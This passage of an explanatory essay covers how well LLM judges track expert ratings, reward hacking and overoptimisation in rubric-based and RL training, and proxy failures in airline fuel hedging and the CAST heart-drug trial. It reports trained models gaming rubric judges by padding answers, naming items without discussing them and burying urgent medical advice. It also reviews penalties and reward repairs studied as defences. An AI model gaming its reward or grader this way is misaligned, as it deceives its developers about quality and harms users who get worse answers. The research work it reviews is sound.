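Attenuation also explains how the judge in EuroExec could agree with experts better than they agreed with each other. The judge may follow the experts' shared opinion more closely than a single expert does, which is a simpler explanation than the one Arnal and colleagues give. They call the result an artefact of the judge's more extreme scores, but Kendall's coefficient depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores cannot raise it. The judge's scores were still inaccurate, and Arnal and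 colleagues are right that it overrated the best models and underrated the weakest.

The table corrects the earlier measurements for noise in the human ratings. It treats kappas and rank correlations as ordinary correlations, so the figures are rough. The METR row uses METR's own adjustment instead of the formula.

| Study | Cheap signal and human standard | Measured correlation | Corrected correlation | Standard deviation left |
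|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests, one maintainer | 0.46 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, median of three experts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5, average of 36 people | 0.66 | 0.69 | 72% |
| Arnal and colleagues | DeepSeek v4-Pro, average of two experts | 0.75 | 0.9 | 44% |

Noise explains much of the shortfall in EuroExec but very little in the advertising study, where the average of 36 people is already reliable. The 0.9 for EuroExec also overstates how good the judge is, because the fixed list of models would reach roughly 0.85 after the same correction.

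In the study of empathy, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the expert panel somewhat less than another expert would have. Its typical kappa against the median of three experts was 0.60, while a fourth expert as reliable as those three would score about 0.68. The kappa between experts was only 0.58 because each expert was compared with one other expert instead of the panel's median.

The last column also shows when replacing the experts is worthwhile. If the penalty for leaving an output unassessed is $10, the break-even formula given earlier means that a judge with a correlation of 0.67 has to save more than $7.40 per output, and one with a correlation of 0.9 has to save more than $4.40.

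All four signals are good enough to supplement experts. How much they help depends on their uncorrected correlation with a single review, because the overseer pays for noisy reviews and has to average out their noise. With a true correlation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.52, each expert review used with a judge is worth at most 1.7 reviews used without one, rather than the 5.3 that a correlation of 0.9 would suggest.

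A model judge does not have to be perfect to replace a human rater, who is also imperfect. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this argument into a statistical test that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the model or that rater agrees better with the others, with an allowance in the model's favour because human raters cost more. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

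Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination passed. This count is generous because up to 24 combinations were tried and only one had to pass. The test also becomes easier as the human raters become less reliable, so a pass shows only that a model can replace another rater of the same kind, whose judgement may be far from a careful expert's.

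The correction for attenuation has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the experts' errors are independent of each other and of the judge's. If experts and judge all overrate confident answers, for example, the corrected correlation will be too high. Disagreement between experts may also reflect real differences of opinion rather than noise.

### Whether the two ratings measure the same thing

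A judge model can agree with an expert without measuring the same quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument using measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with measuring abstract qualities. A new measure has convergent validity if it correlates with an accepted measure of the same quality, and discriminant validity if it does not also pick up other qualities. Early research on judge models mostly tested convergent validity.

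The rubric scores in EuroExec show how misleading the first test can be on its own. An expert's score for whether a plan was concrete and realistic had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of the same expert's other four scores. So a proxy that reported that average and ignored the plan would have a correlation of 0.82 with the expert's score for the plan.

In the study of empathy, even the experts struggled to separate some of the dimensions. All three dimensions in one set of guidelines, and eight of the nine in another, overlapped so strongly that Kumar and colleagues question whether scoring them separately is useful. A judge can therefore agree well with experts on each of these dimensions by measuring only an overall impression.

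Sometimes the judge and the human raters get different instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores. Only one gave the judge the original definition of fluency, and that paper added a reference to "disfluency", a problem with speech. The human raters had compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale, while the judges scored summaries one at a time or in pairs, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

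A judge can also measure how plausible an answer sounds when the experts are checking whether it is true. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one gave a price range.

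Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, of the company Hosho, also tested three judges on a larger collection of claims that people had checked against source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Access to the sources made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

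Some newer judges look for evidence themselves by running code, opening files or searching for references. They can check facts that are missing from the text they are given, but they are not always better. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

An overseer can test directly whether a judge measures the right quality, rather than one that often accompanies it, by collecting outputs that have only one of the two, such as short, careful answers and long, careless ones. An ordinary sample may contain few such answers, so the scores of a judge that rewards length can still correlate highly with experts' ratings.

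## Training experiments in which the proxy becomes the goal

Training changes which outputs a model produces, so it can change how closely a proxy rating tracks expert judgement even if the judge and the experts stay the same.

Suppose a judge's ratings and the experts' scores both have a standard deviation of 1 point, and correlate at 0.9 for almost all of a model's answers. One answer in 10,000 follows a template that the judge rates 10 points above average and the experts rate 5 points below. These answers are so rare that they lower the overall correlation only from 0.90 to 0.89. If experts review 1,000 random answers, they have a 90% chance of seeing none that use the template. But a model that learns to get the highest rating will use the template for every answer, and its average expert score will fall by 5 points.

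Rating errors cause this problem when they systematically favour some outputs over others, because the model can learn to produce the favoured outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, the judge's biases and random noise. The noise mostly averages out. A constant bias is harmless because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, it can't make true quality fall while the rating rises.

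### A curve that rises and then falls

Tracking the true quality of a model's answers throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by using a large reward model in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in many pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

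Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, while reinforcement learning trains the model itself to score higher. In both cases, they measured how far the outputs had moved using the KL divergence, in nats. It is calculated by finding how many times more likely each answer from the new model has become, then averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios.

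If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score is approximately

- best-of-n: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution with a constant correlation, the gold score could rise in a straight line with d. The α term has this shape, and β describes how quickly the relation breaks down. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it gets back there at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

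Larger proxy models reached higher peaks. Subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, a common remedy, worked less well. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it helped about as much as stopping earlier.

The gold scores came from a model rather than a person, so the curve shows how two models' scores diverge. The experiment did not establish whether newer and better judges would fail in the same way.

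### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

When a task has no answer key or test suite, developers now often train models using a rubric, a checklist written for each question. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these decisions.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but had no part in the training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and wrongly credited 10% of them, while the strong judge agreed on 92%.

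Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's 10% error rate before training was therefore a poor guide to how much of the later improvement would be false.

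HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, served as a separate check. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

A better judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubric was itself an incomplete proxy. When panel models could see the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for accuracy and 2.9 points lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

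*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to the way the rubric adds up its criteria. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on other criteria, which physicians had agreed on and the training never used. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in text.

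When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the most important decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as merely rewording an answer changed it. An overseer can run this kind of test with little effort before deciding whether to train on a rubric.

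The score on the separate criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. Models rather than physicians judged the final answers in both papers, so the exact size of the losses is uncertain. But in medicine, two judge models from different companies both preferred the untrained model even without a rubric.

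### Defining reward hacking by correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect these failures directly to the correlation between proxy and target. They start from a base policy, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. For a chatbot, the base policy is the model before it trains on the proxy. They then define two terms:

- A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r, greater than zero, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
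- *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy is a natural threshold for failure, because a developer whose trained model earns less true reward than the base policy would have done better not to train it. By this definition, a model past the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve is over-optimised, but it is not reward hacking until its true reward falls below the base policy's.

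Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | What the proxy encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Short average commute | High average speed | Stopping on the slip road so that cars on the highway never have to slow down |
| Pandemic control | Balance of health, economic and political costs | The same without some political costs | Lockdowns without regard to those costs |
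| Glucose control | Low health risk for a simulated diabetes patient | Mainly low spending on insulin | Giving too little insulin |
| Chatbot | Score from a large reward model | Score from a much smaller one | Nonsensical text |
| Tomato watering | Number of plants watered | The same, plus a reward for standing in a sprinkler | Standing where all the plants look watered |

In all five, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under the base policy. After training on the proxy alone, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. The next table gives median true rewards over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better. The penalties discourage moving away from the base policy, and the "usual penalty" is the KL penalty common in chatbot training.

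| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

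Without a penalty, the glucose controller did about eight times as badly as the base policy. With the best penalty, training on the same flawed proxy produced 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation, the figure was only 21%. There is no comparable figure for the chatbot because the large reward model was itself a proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model could hack it too with enough training.

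### How far a correlation can be trusted

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. The limit depends on the correlation and on how far training moves the policy, which they measure with the chi-squared divergence, χ². For a chatbot, χ² is the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers, minus 1. A model that produces only the top-rated tenth of its old answers, in their old proportions, has a χ² of 10 − 1 = 9.

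The proof is short. Let f be the proxy reward and s the true reward, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The difference f − rs then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². Suppose training raises the average proxy reward by g and the average true reward by G, so the average of f − rs is now g − rG. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can't move an average by more than the square root of its variance times χ². Therefore

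G ≥ ( g − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ) / r.

The true reward is certain to improve as long as χ² is below g²/(1 − r²). For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, this limit is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 2.8 at 0.8, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. These limits equal 1/(1 − r²), which is also the largest gain per expert review in prediction-powered inference.

In a cross-hedge, the residual variance 1 − r² is fixed, but here training multiplies its effect. At a correlation of 0.8, a developer could lose 60% of a standard deviation times √χ², which grows as training continues.

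Suppose a company optimises for ratings by discarding low-rated answers rather than by training the model. If the ratings are normally distributed, the bound guarantees an improvement as long as the company keeps at least the top 11% of answers when the correlation is 0.8, or the top 0.2% when it is 0.99. This holds for any distribution of true quality.

Training usually moves a language model much further than this. Because χ² is at least e^KL − 1, the limits of 2.8 and 50 correspond to KL divergences of at most 1.3 and 3.9 nats. KL divergence adds up over the tokens, or word fragments, of an answer, so a 300-token answer reaches 3.9 nats if each token contributes 0.013 on average. A larger proxy gain raises the limit, but the limit in nats grows only logarithmically with the gain, so heavily trained models will often exceed it.

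A model can exceed the limit and still improve, because the bound gives only a minimum for the change in true reward. Suppose the proxy and true rewards follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, and training shifts the proxy's distribution up by two standard deviations without changing its relation to the true reward. The true reward then rises by 1.6 standard deviations. But χ² is about 54, far above the limit of 11, and the bound guarantees only that the true reward hasn't fallen by more than 3.0 standard deviations.

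The guarantee also requires the trained policy to do only things that the base policy had some chance of doing. If a chatbot learns a trick that the original model would never have produced, the old correlation provides no evidence about that trick.

### Rare but enormous errors

Two proxies can have the same correlation with true reward but differ greatly in their largest errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how this affects training with the usual KL penalty. If errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, the best policy can reach any level of true reward as the penalty weakens. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common, some policies earn unlimited proxy reward while being no better than the base policy.

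For example, suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than x points is 1/x³, and these errors are independent of true quality. An error of more than a million points then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy gives such an answer once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000 points, but its average true quality doesn't change. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.03 nats, because the logarithm of the increase in probability is small and is multiplied by one in 1,000. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 500 million nats.

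A penalty based on χ² far outweighs this policy's proxy gain. The policy's χ² is about 10¹², so at a correlation of 0.8, the term that Laidlaw and colleagues subtract is about 600,000 points, while the gain is between 1,000 and 2,000.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Their result is therefore a warning about future reward signals, not an explanation of the failures above. The small model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raised its score just by writing longer answers and mentioning more items, without relying on a very rare error.

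### Staying near the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training method. The policy maximises

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty: 0.6σ at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.14σ at 0.99.

In the odd template example, suppose the model starts using the template for an extra 1% of its answers. Its average rating rises by 0.1 points, but √χ² rises to 1 and the penalty is about 0.46 points. The change therefore lowers the model's net reward, even though the overseer may never have seen the template.

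The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' actions in each situation. This is not enough for the glucose controller, because giving slightly less insulin at every step changes each action very little but eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They prove that no penalty in a broad class based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward in every environment. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

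In the chatbot experiment, the χ² penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty on average but much more reliable. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, models trained with the χ² penalty beat the base model between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. With the KL penalty, four runs did about as well, but one won only 12% of comparisons.

The method requires a reasonably good base policy and rules out improvements far from it. In environments other than the chatbot, it also needs an extra network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate how far the policy has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy could improve both rewards but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain, so a developer who insists on the guarantee would never change the base policy.

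The largest hidden difficulty is setting the strength of the penalty, λ. The results in the table use the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer can find that strength only by measuring the true target. For the glucose controller, the best λ was 0.01. A λ of 0.0025 gave a true reward of −93.3 and a λ of 0.05 gave −113.3, both worse than the base policy's −72.6. The best λ was 0.2σ in all four environments other than the chatbot. According to the formula, 0.2σ is the right strength for a correlation of 0.98, but a weaker penalty than the formula requires may also work well when the proxy's errors are not the worst possible ones.

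*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that adding a KL penalty to medical training restored the quality of the answers only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning. That agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding, but the chatbot experiment showed a small real gain from the same kind of penalty. A developer can also stop training early, but needs to know when. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with the weak judge, the judge's score did not help identify that point, because it was highest at or near the end of training.

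Mahmoud and colleagues did find a cheaper signal than the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as training taught the model what the rubric rewarded. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point was within 100 steps of the panel's. But they trained only once in each setting, and the signal is itself a proxy and might fail if developers trained on it.

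### Training against the worst possible reward

A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with many different true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the notation used above, they show that

G ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

The first term, rg, is the gain a hedger would predict if the correlation stayed constant. The second is the most harm that could come from the part of the true reward unrelated to the proxy. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of two standard deviations, this improves the guarantee from −3.0 to −2.6.

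The new bound reaches zero at the same point as the old one, when χ² = g²/(1 − r²). So Liu, Sun and Zheng's method gives a more accurate worst case, but does not extend how far a developer can train with a guaranteed improvement. In their experiments, it did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method under the worst-case reward, and its results varied less when the correlation changed.

The policy becomes more cautious, giving up improvements to protect against a worst-case true reward that is usually not the actual one. The developer also has to choose the correlation r. Relative to the proxy reward, the penalty has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.75 at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.73 at 0.5. Assuming 0.5 when the true figure is 0.8 therefore more than doubles the penalty, while the opposite mistake removes the guarantee. The method also relies on accurate estimates of how far the policy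 has moved.

The worst case becomes less extreme if the developer knows which features matter, such as speed, commute time and safety for a traffic controller, even if not how much weight each should get. Liu, Sun and Zheng have a version for this situation. It also shows which weights would do the most damage, so a person can check whether those weights are plausible.

### Repairing the reward

A developer can also fix the proxy itself, and some repairs to rubrics need no new expert judgements. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the medical model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and its rubric score from 32.1 to 35.0. Its score on the physicians' criteria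 was still below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because a model can still collect points by adding material for several groups.

*Rubric Dropout* removes random criteria at every training step, so the model never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.

These repairs work only on faults that someone has anticipated. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use training to find faults instead. They train a policy on the proxy and have people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. They use these preferences to train a network that learns a correction to add to the proxy. They then train a new policy on the corrected reward and repeat the process.

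This resembles prediction-powered inference, except that the expensive judgements are concentrated on the trained policy's outputs, where the proxy is most likely to be wrong, rather than on a random sample of ordinary outputs. In the odd-template example, a review of 1,000 random answers before training would probably miss the problem, but after training on the judge's ratings, almost any answer would reveal it.

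When people prefer the reference policy and the proxy does not, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour people disliked. Where people and the proxy agree, it leaves the proxy mostly unchanged. The method is based on the assumption that proxies usually err by overrating bad behaviour, but it also worked when the researchers tested it on proxies with other kinds of error.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. In all four, the final policies were better than the reference policy and at least as good as those from the other methods they tried, which included Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties and learning a reward entirely from preferences. The method needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Even with a random reference policy, it matched or beat the other methods.

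This requires new human judgements and another round of training each time. The experiments simulated the human preferences from the true reward, because asking real experts would have been too expensive. Real experts would be less consistent than simulated ones and might miss subtle failures.

A corrected reward can fail again if training continues. In the glucose environment, longer training on the final corrected reward eventually made the patient's results worse, because the policy had moved beyond the behaviour that the comparisons covered. In the traffic and pandemic environments, policies trained for longer did as well or better.

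## Field records of three proxies that stopped tracking their targets

In the training experiments, proxies failed because models learned to exploit them. A proxy can also fail because of an event outside its users' control, or because a treatment changes the proxy without helping the target. The cases below are a fuel hedge that broke down in 2011, a group of heart drugs that increased deaths, and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

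### A pipeline bottleneck spoils a fuel hedge

Jet fuel has no large futures market of its own, so airlines hedge with contracts on crude oil and gasoline as well as heating oil, according to Southwest Airlines' quarterly financial report (*10-Q*, 2011). Osipovich's *WTI-Brent spread volatility disrupts hedging programmes* reports that most US airlines used West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the American benchmark crude. Meyer's *Delta Air Lines shifts fuel hedges out of US benchmark* (Financial Times, 2011) adds that airlines tended to prefer crude to refined products because its market was more transparent and more active.

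WTI had also been a good guide to oil prices elsewhere. Its price historically stayed within about $5 a barrel of Brent, the European benchmark, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *This Week In Petroleum*.

The delivery point for WTI futures is Cushing, Oklahoma, an inland storage hub. In early 2011, an extension of the Keystone pipeline began carrying more Canadian crude to Cushing, and shale production in North Dakota was also growing. Pipelines could not carry all this oil to the Gulf Coast refineries, and rail and trucks were expensive. The glut held down WTI prices, while jet fuel prices kept rising with Brent.

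EIA's *Spread between WTI and Brent prices narrows* (2011) reports a record gap of $29.70 a barrel on 22 September 2011. The gap fell below $10 after 16 November, when the companies behind the Seaway pipeline announced a plan to reverse it to carry oil from Cushing to the Gulf Coast. It then widened again, averaging $18 in 2012 according to RBN Energy's *Brent and WTI Take Separate Paths Again* (2013), and did not come close to zero until July 2013.

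Suppose an airline bought WTI contracts when Brent cost $5 more than WTI and settled them on the day the gap reached its record. If jet fuel moved with Brent, the contracts would have paid $24.70 a barrel, or 59 cents a gallon, less than the airline needed. Delta Air Lines paid an average of $3.22 a gallon in the second quarter of 2011, so the shortfall would have been about 18% of the fuel price.

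Delta, which spent $7.6 billion on fuel and related taxes in 2010, was among the airlines that changed their hedges. In March 2011 it told an investor conference that it would reshape its hedge portfolio (CAPA, *Delta to retire 120 fleet, reshape hedge portfolio, reduce Memphis departures*, 2011). By then jet fuel had risen 27% since the start of the year, and WTI had lagged behind. Meyer quotes Delta's president, Ed Bastian, as saying the airline had moved "nearly all" of its WTI positions to Brent or heating oil within 45 days.

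That was somewhat optimistic. In its April results, Delta Air Lines (2011) said only that it had changed most of these positions, and WTI still made up 30% of its hedges for the third quarter. The July results (Delta Air Lines, 2011) show that the change was almost complete. The table gives the share of expected fuel use that Delta had hedged with each product.

| Hedging product | July–September, as of 21 April | July–September, as of 22 July | October–December, as of 21 April | October–December, as of 22 July |
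|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTI | 12% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Heating oil | 20% | 33% | 16% | 34% |
| Brent | 8% | 11% | 3% | 14% |
| Jet fuel | – | 1% | – | 6% |
| Total | 40% | 45% | 20% | 55% |

Delta's fuel hedges gained $118 million in the second quarter, after subtracting the cost of the options. A hedge that tracks badly can still make money when all oil prices rise, but it makes less than the airline needs.

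At the end of September 2011, Southwest Airlines still described its fuel hedging in terms of WTI prices. For the third quarter, it reported a loss of $85 million on the "ineffective" part of its fuel hedges, which is the change in their value beyond the change in its expected fuel costs. A year earlier, it had reported a gain of $24 million on that part. The figures cover all of Southwest's fuel hedges that qualified for special accounting treatment, so WTI may not explain the whole loss.

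*2012 Fuel Hedging at JetBlue Airways*, a Darden business school case, describes airlines that were unsure about leaving WTI because they worried the gap might be temporary. If it closed, WTI would rise faster than Brent, and an airline that had already sold its WTI contracts would miss the recovery. This happened in the autumn of 2011, when WTI rose $23 a barrel between October and November and Brent rose only about $7. An airline that switched in late September would have locked in its shortfall just before the gap narrowed. Staying with WTI would have recovered $16 a barrel, but the airline would have faced another wide gap in 2012.

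### The accountants' test of a good hedge

Finance has had a formal test of whether a hedge works well enough, used in accounting to decide when a company should report gains and losses on its hedges. An airline that hedges next year's fuel would normally report changes in the value of the contracts at once, long before it buys the fuel. Hedge accounting lets the airline hold back the effective part of those changes and report it alongside the cost of the fuel when the fuel is used.

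The international standard IAS 39 allowed this only for a "highly effective" hedge. Over a past period, the hedge's value had to have changed by 80% to 125% of the change in the hedged item's value. If fuel costs rose by $10 million, the hedge had to gain between $8 million and $12.5 million. The company also had to expect the hedge to work in future. The original wording for this forward-looking test, "almost fully offset", was even stricter, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 39 Financial Instruments*.

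Even a range as wide as 80% to 125% is hard for a cross-hedge to stay inside. Suppose the two price changes are jointly normal with equal volatility and correlation ρ, and the company hedges one for one. The ratio of the changes then follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on ρ with scale √(1 − ρ²). We can use this distribution to calculate how often the hedge passes.

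| Correlation ρ | Share of periods in which the ratio is between 80% and 125% |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 64% |
| 0.999 | 87% |

Even at a correlation of 0.99, the hedge fails in more than a third of periods. Many of these failures don't matter because prices have barely moved. If fuel costs rise by $100,000 and the hedge gains $50,000, the ratio is only 50%, but the company is just $50,000 short.

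A company can avoid this noise by estimating the relation over a longer period. Southwest Airlines used regressions and other statistical methods each quarter to compare changes in jet fuel prices with changes in the prices of its hedging products. But a long history hides a recent break. If the correlation was 0.95 for 33 months and 0.5 for the latest three, with the same volatility throughout, the correlation for all 36 months is still 0.91. An overseer who pools a year of expert reviews to check a judge model has the same problem.

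In 2013 the international standard-setter, the IASB, dropped the numerical range. IAS Plus' *IASB finalises IFRS 9 chapter on general hedge accounting* (2013) reports that the new standard also dropped the backward-looking test. In place of the range, a company has to show an "economic relationship" between the hedge and the hedged item, according to PwC's *IASB issues final standard on hedge accounting and amendments to IFRS 9* (2013). In *First Impressions* (2013), KPMG expected airlines to be among the companies that would gain most, because the new rules let a company hedge one component of a price, such as the crude oil component of jet fuel.

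These documents describe the change as a way to bring accounting closer to how companies manage risk, not as a response to the American airlines' trouble with WTI. Southwest reported under American rules, so the change did not apply to it. But the airlines' experience shows a weakness of the new approach. WTI and jet fuel had a sound economic relationship, since refiners make jet fuel from crude oil, and their prices still moved apart.

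### Heart drugs that fixed the symptom and raised deaths

After a heart attack, many people have premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients who have these beats frequently are more likely to die suddenly. The beats were a plausible cause of these deaths because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. A doctor can count premature beats with a portable recorder called a Holter monitor, but finding out whether a drug prevents deaths takes many more patients and much more time.

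The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed premature beats well. US regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a dangerous fast rhythm, sustained ventricular tachycardia, but doctors also gave both drugs to patients with milder problems. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease.

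The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing premature heartbeats saved lives. It recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and checked the effect with a Holter monitor. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 (75%). The trial then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

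The table combines the early results in *Preliminary report* (1989) with the final count in Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). It excludes patients on moricizine and their placebo group. The average follow-up was ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Early results: patients | 730 | 725 |
| Early results: deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
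| Early results: deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Final count: patients | 755 | 743 |
| Final count: deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

In the final count, there was about one extra death for every 21 patients who received encainide or flecainide.

A drug had initially suppressed premature beats in every patient who reached the randomised phase, so by the proxy's standard the treatment had worked in all of them. Because the placebo group had also responded to the drugs before randomisation, a difference in how patients respond can't explain the difference in deaths.

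Checking the correlation more often might not have revealed the problem. Suppose heart damage causes both premature beats and deaths, and a drug removes most of the beats but adds the same amount to every patient's risk of death. Within both the drug group and the placebo group, the patients with the most premature beats would still be the most likely to die. A researcher who measured the correlation in either group would find it intact, and only a comparison between the groups would show that the drug had lowered the proxy and raised deaths.

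This is a simplified model, and Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), a medical journal editorial, notes that the data did not clearly establish why more patients died. Maloney also notes that beta blockers, another group of heart drugs, improved survival in such patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to premature beats. An overseer who chose drugs by how many premature beats they removed could therefore have made the opposite mistake and rejected a drug that worked.

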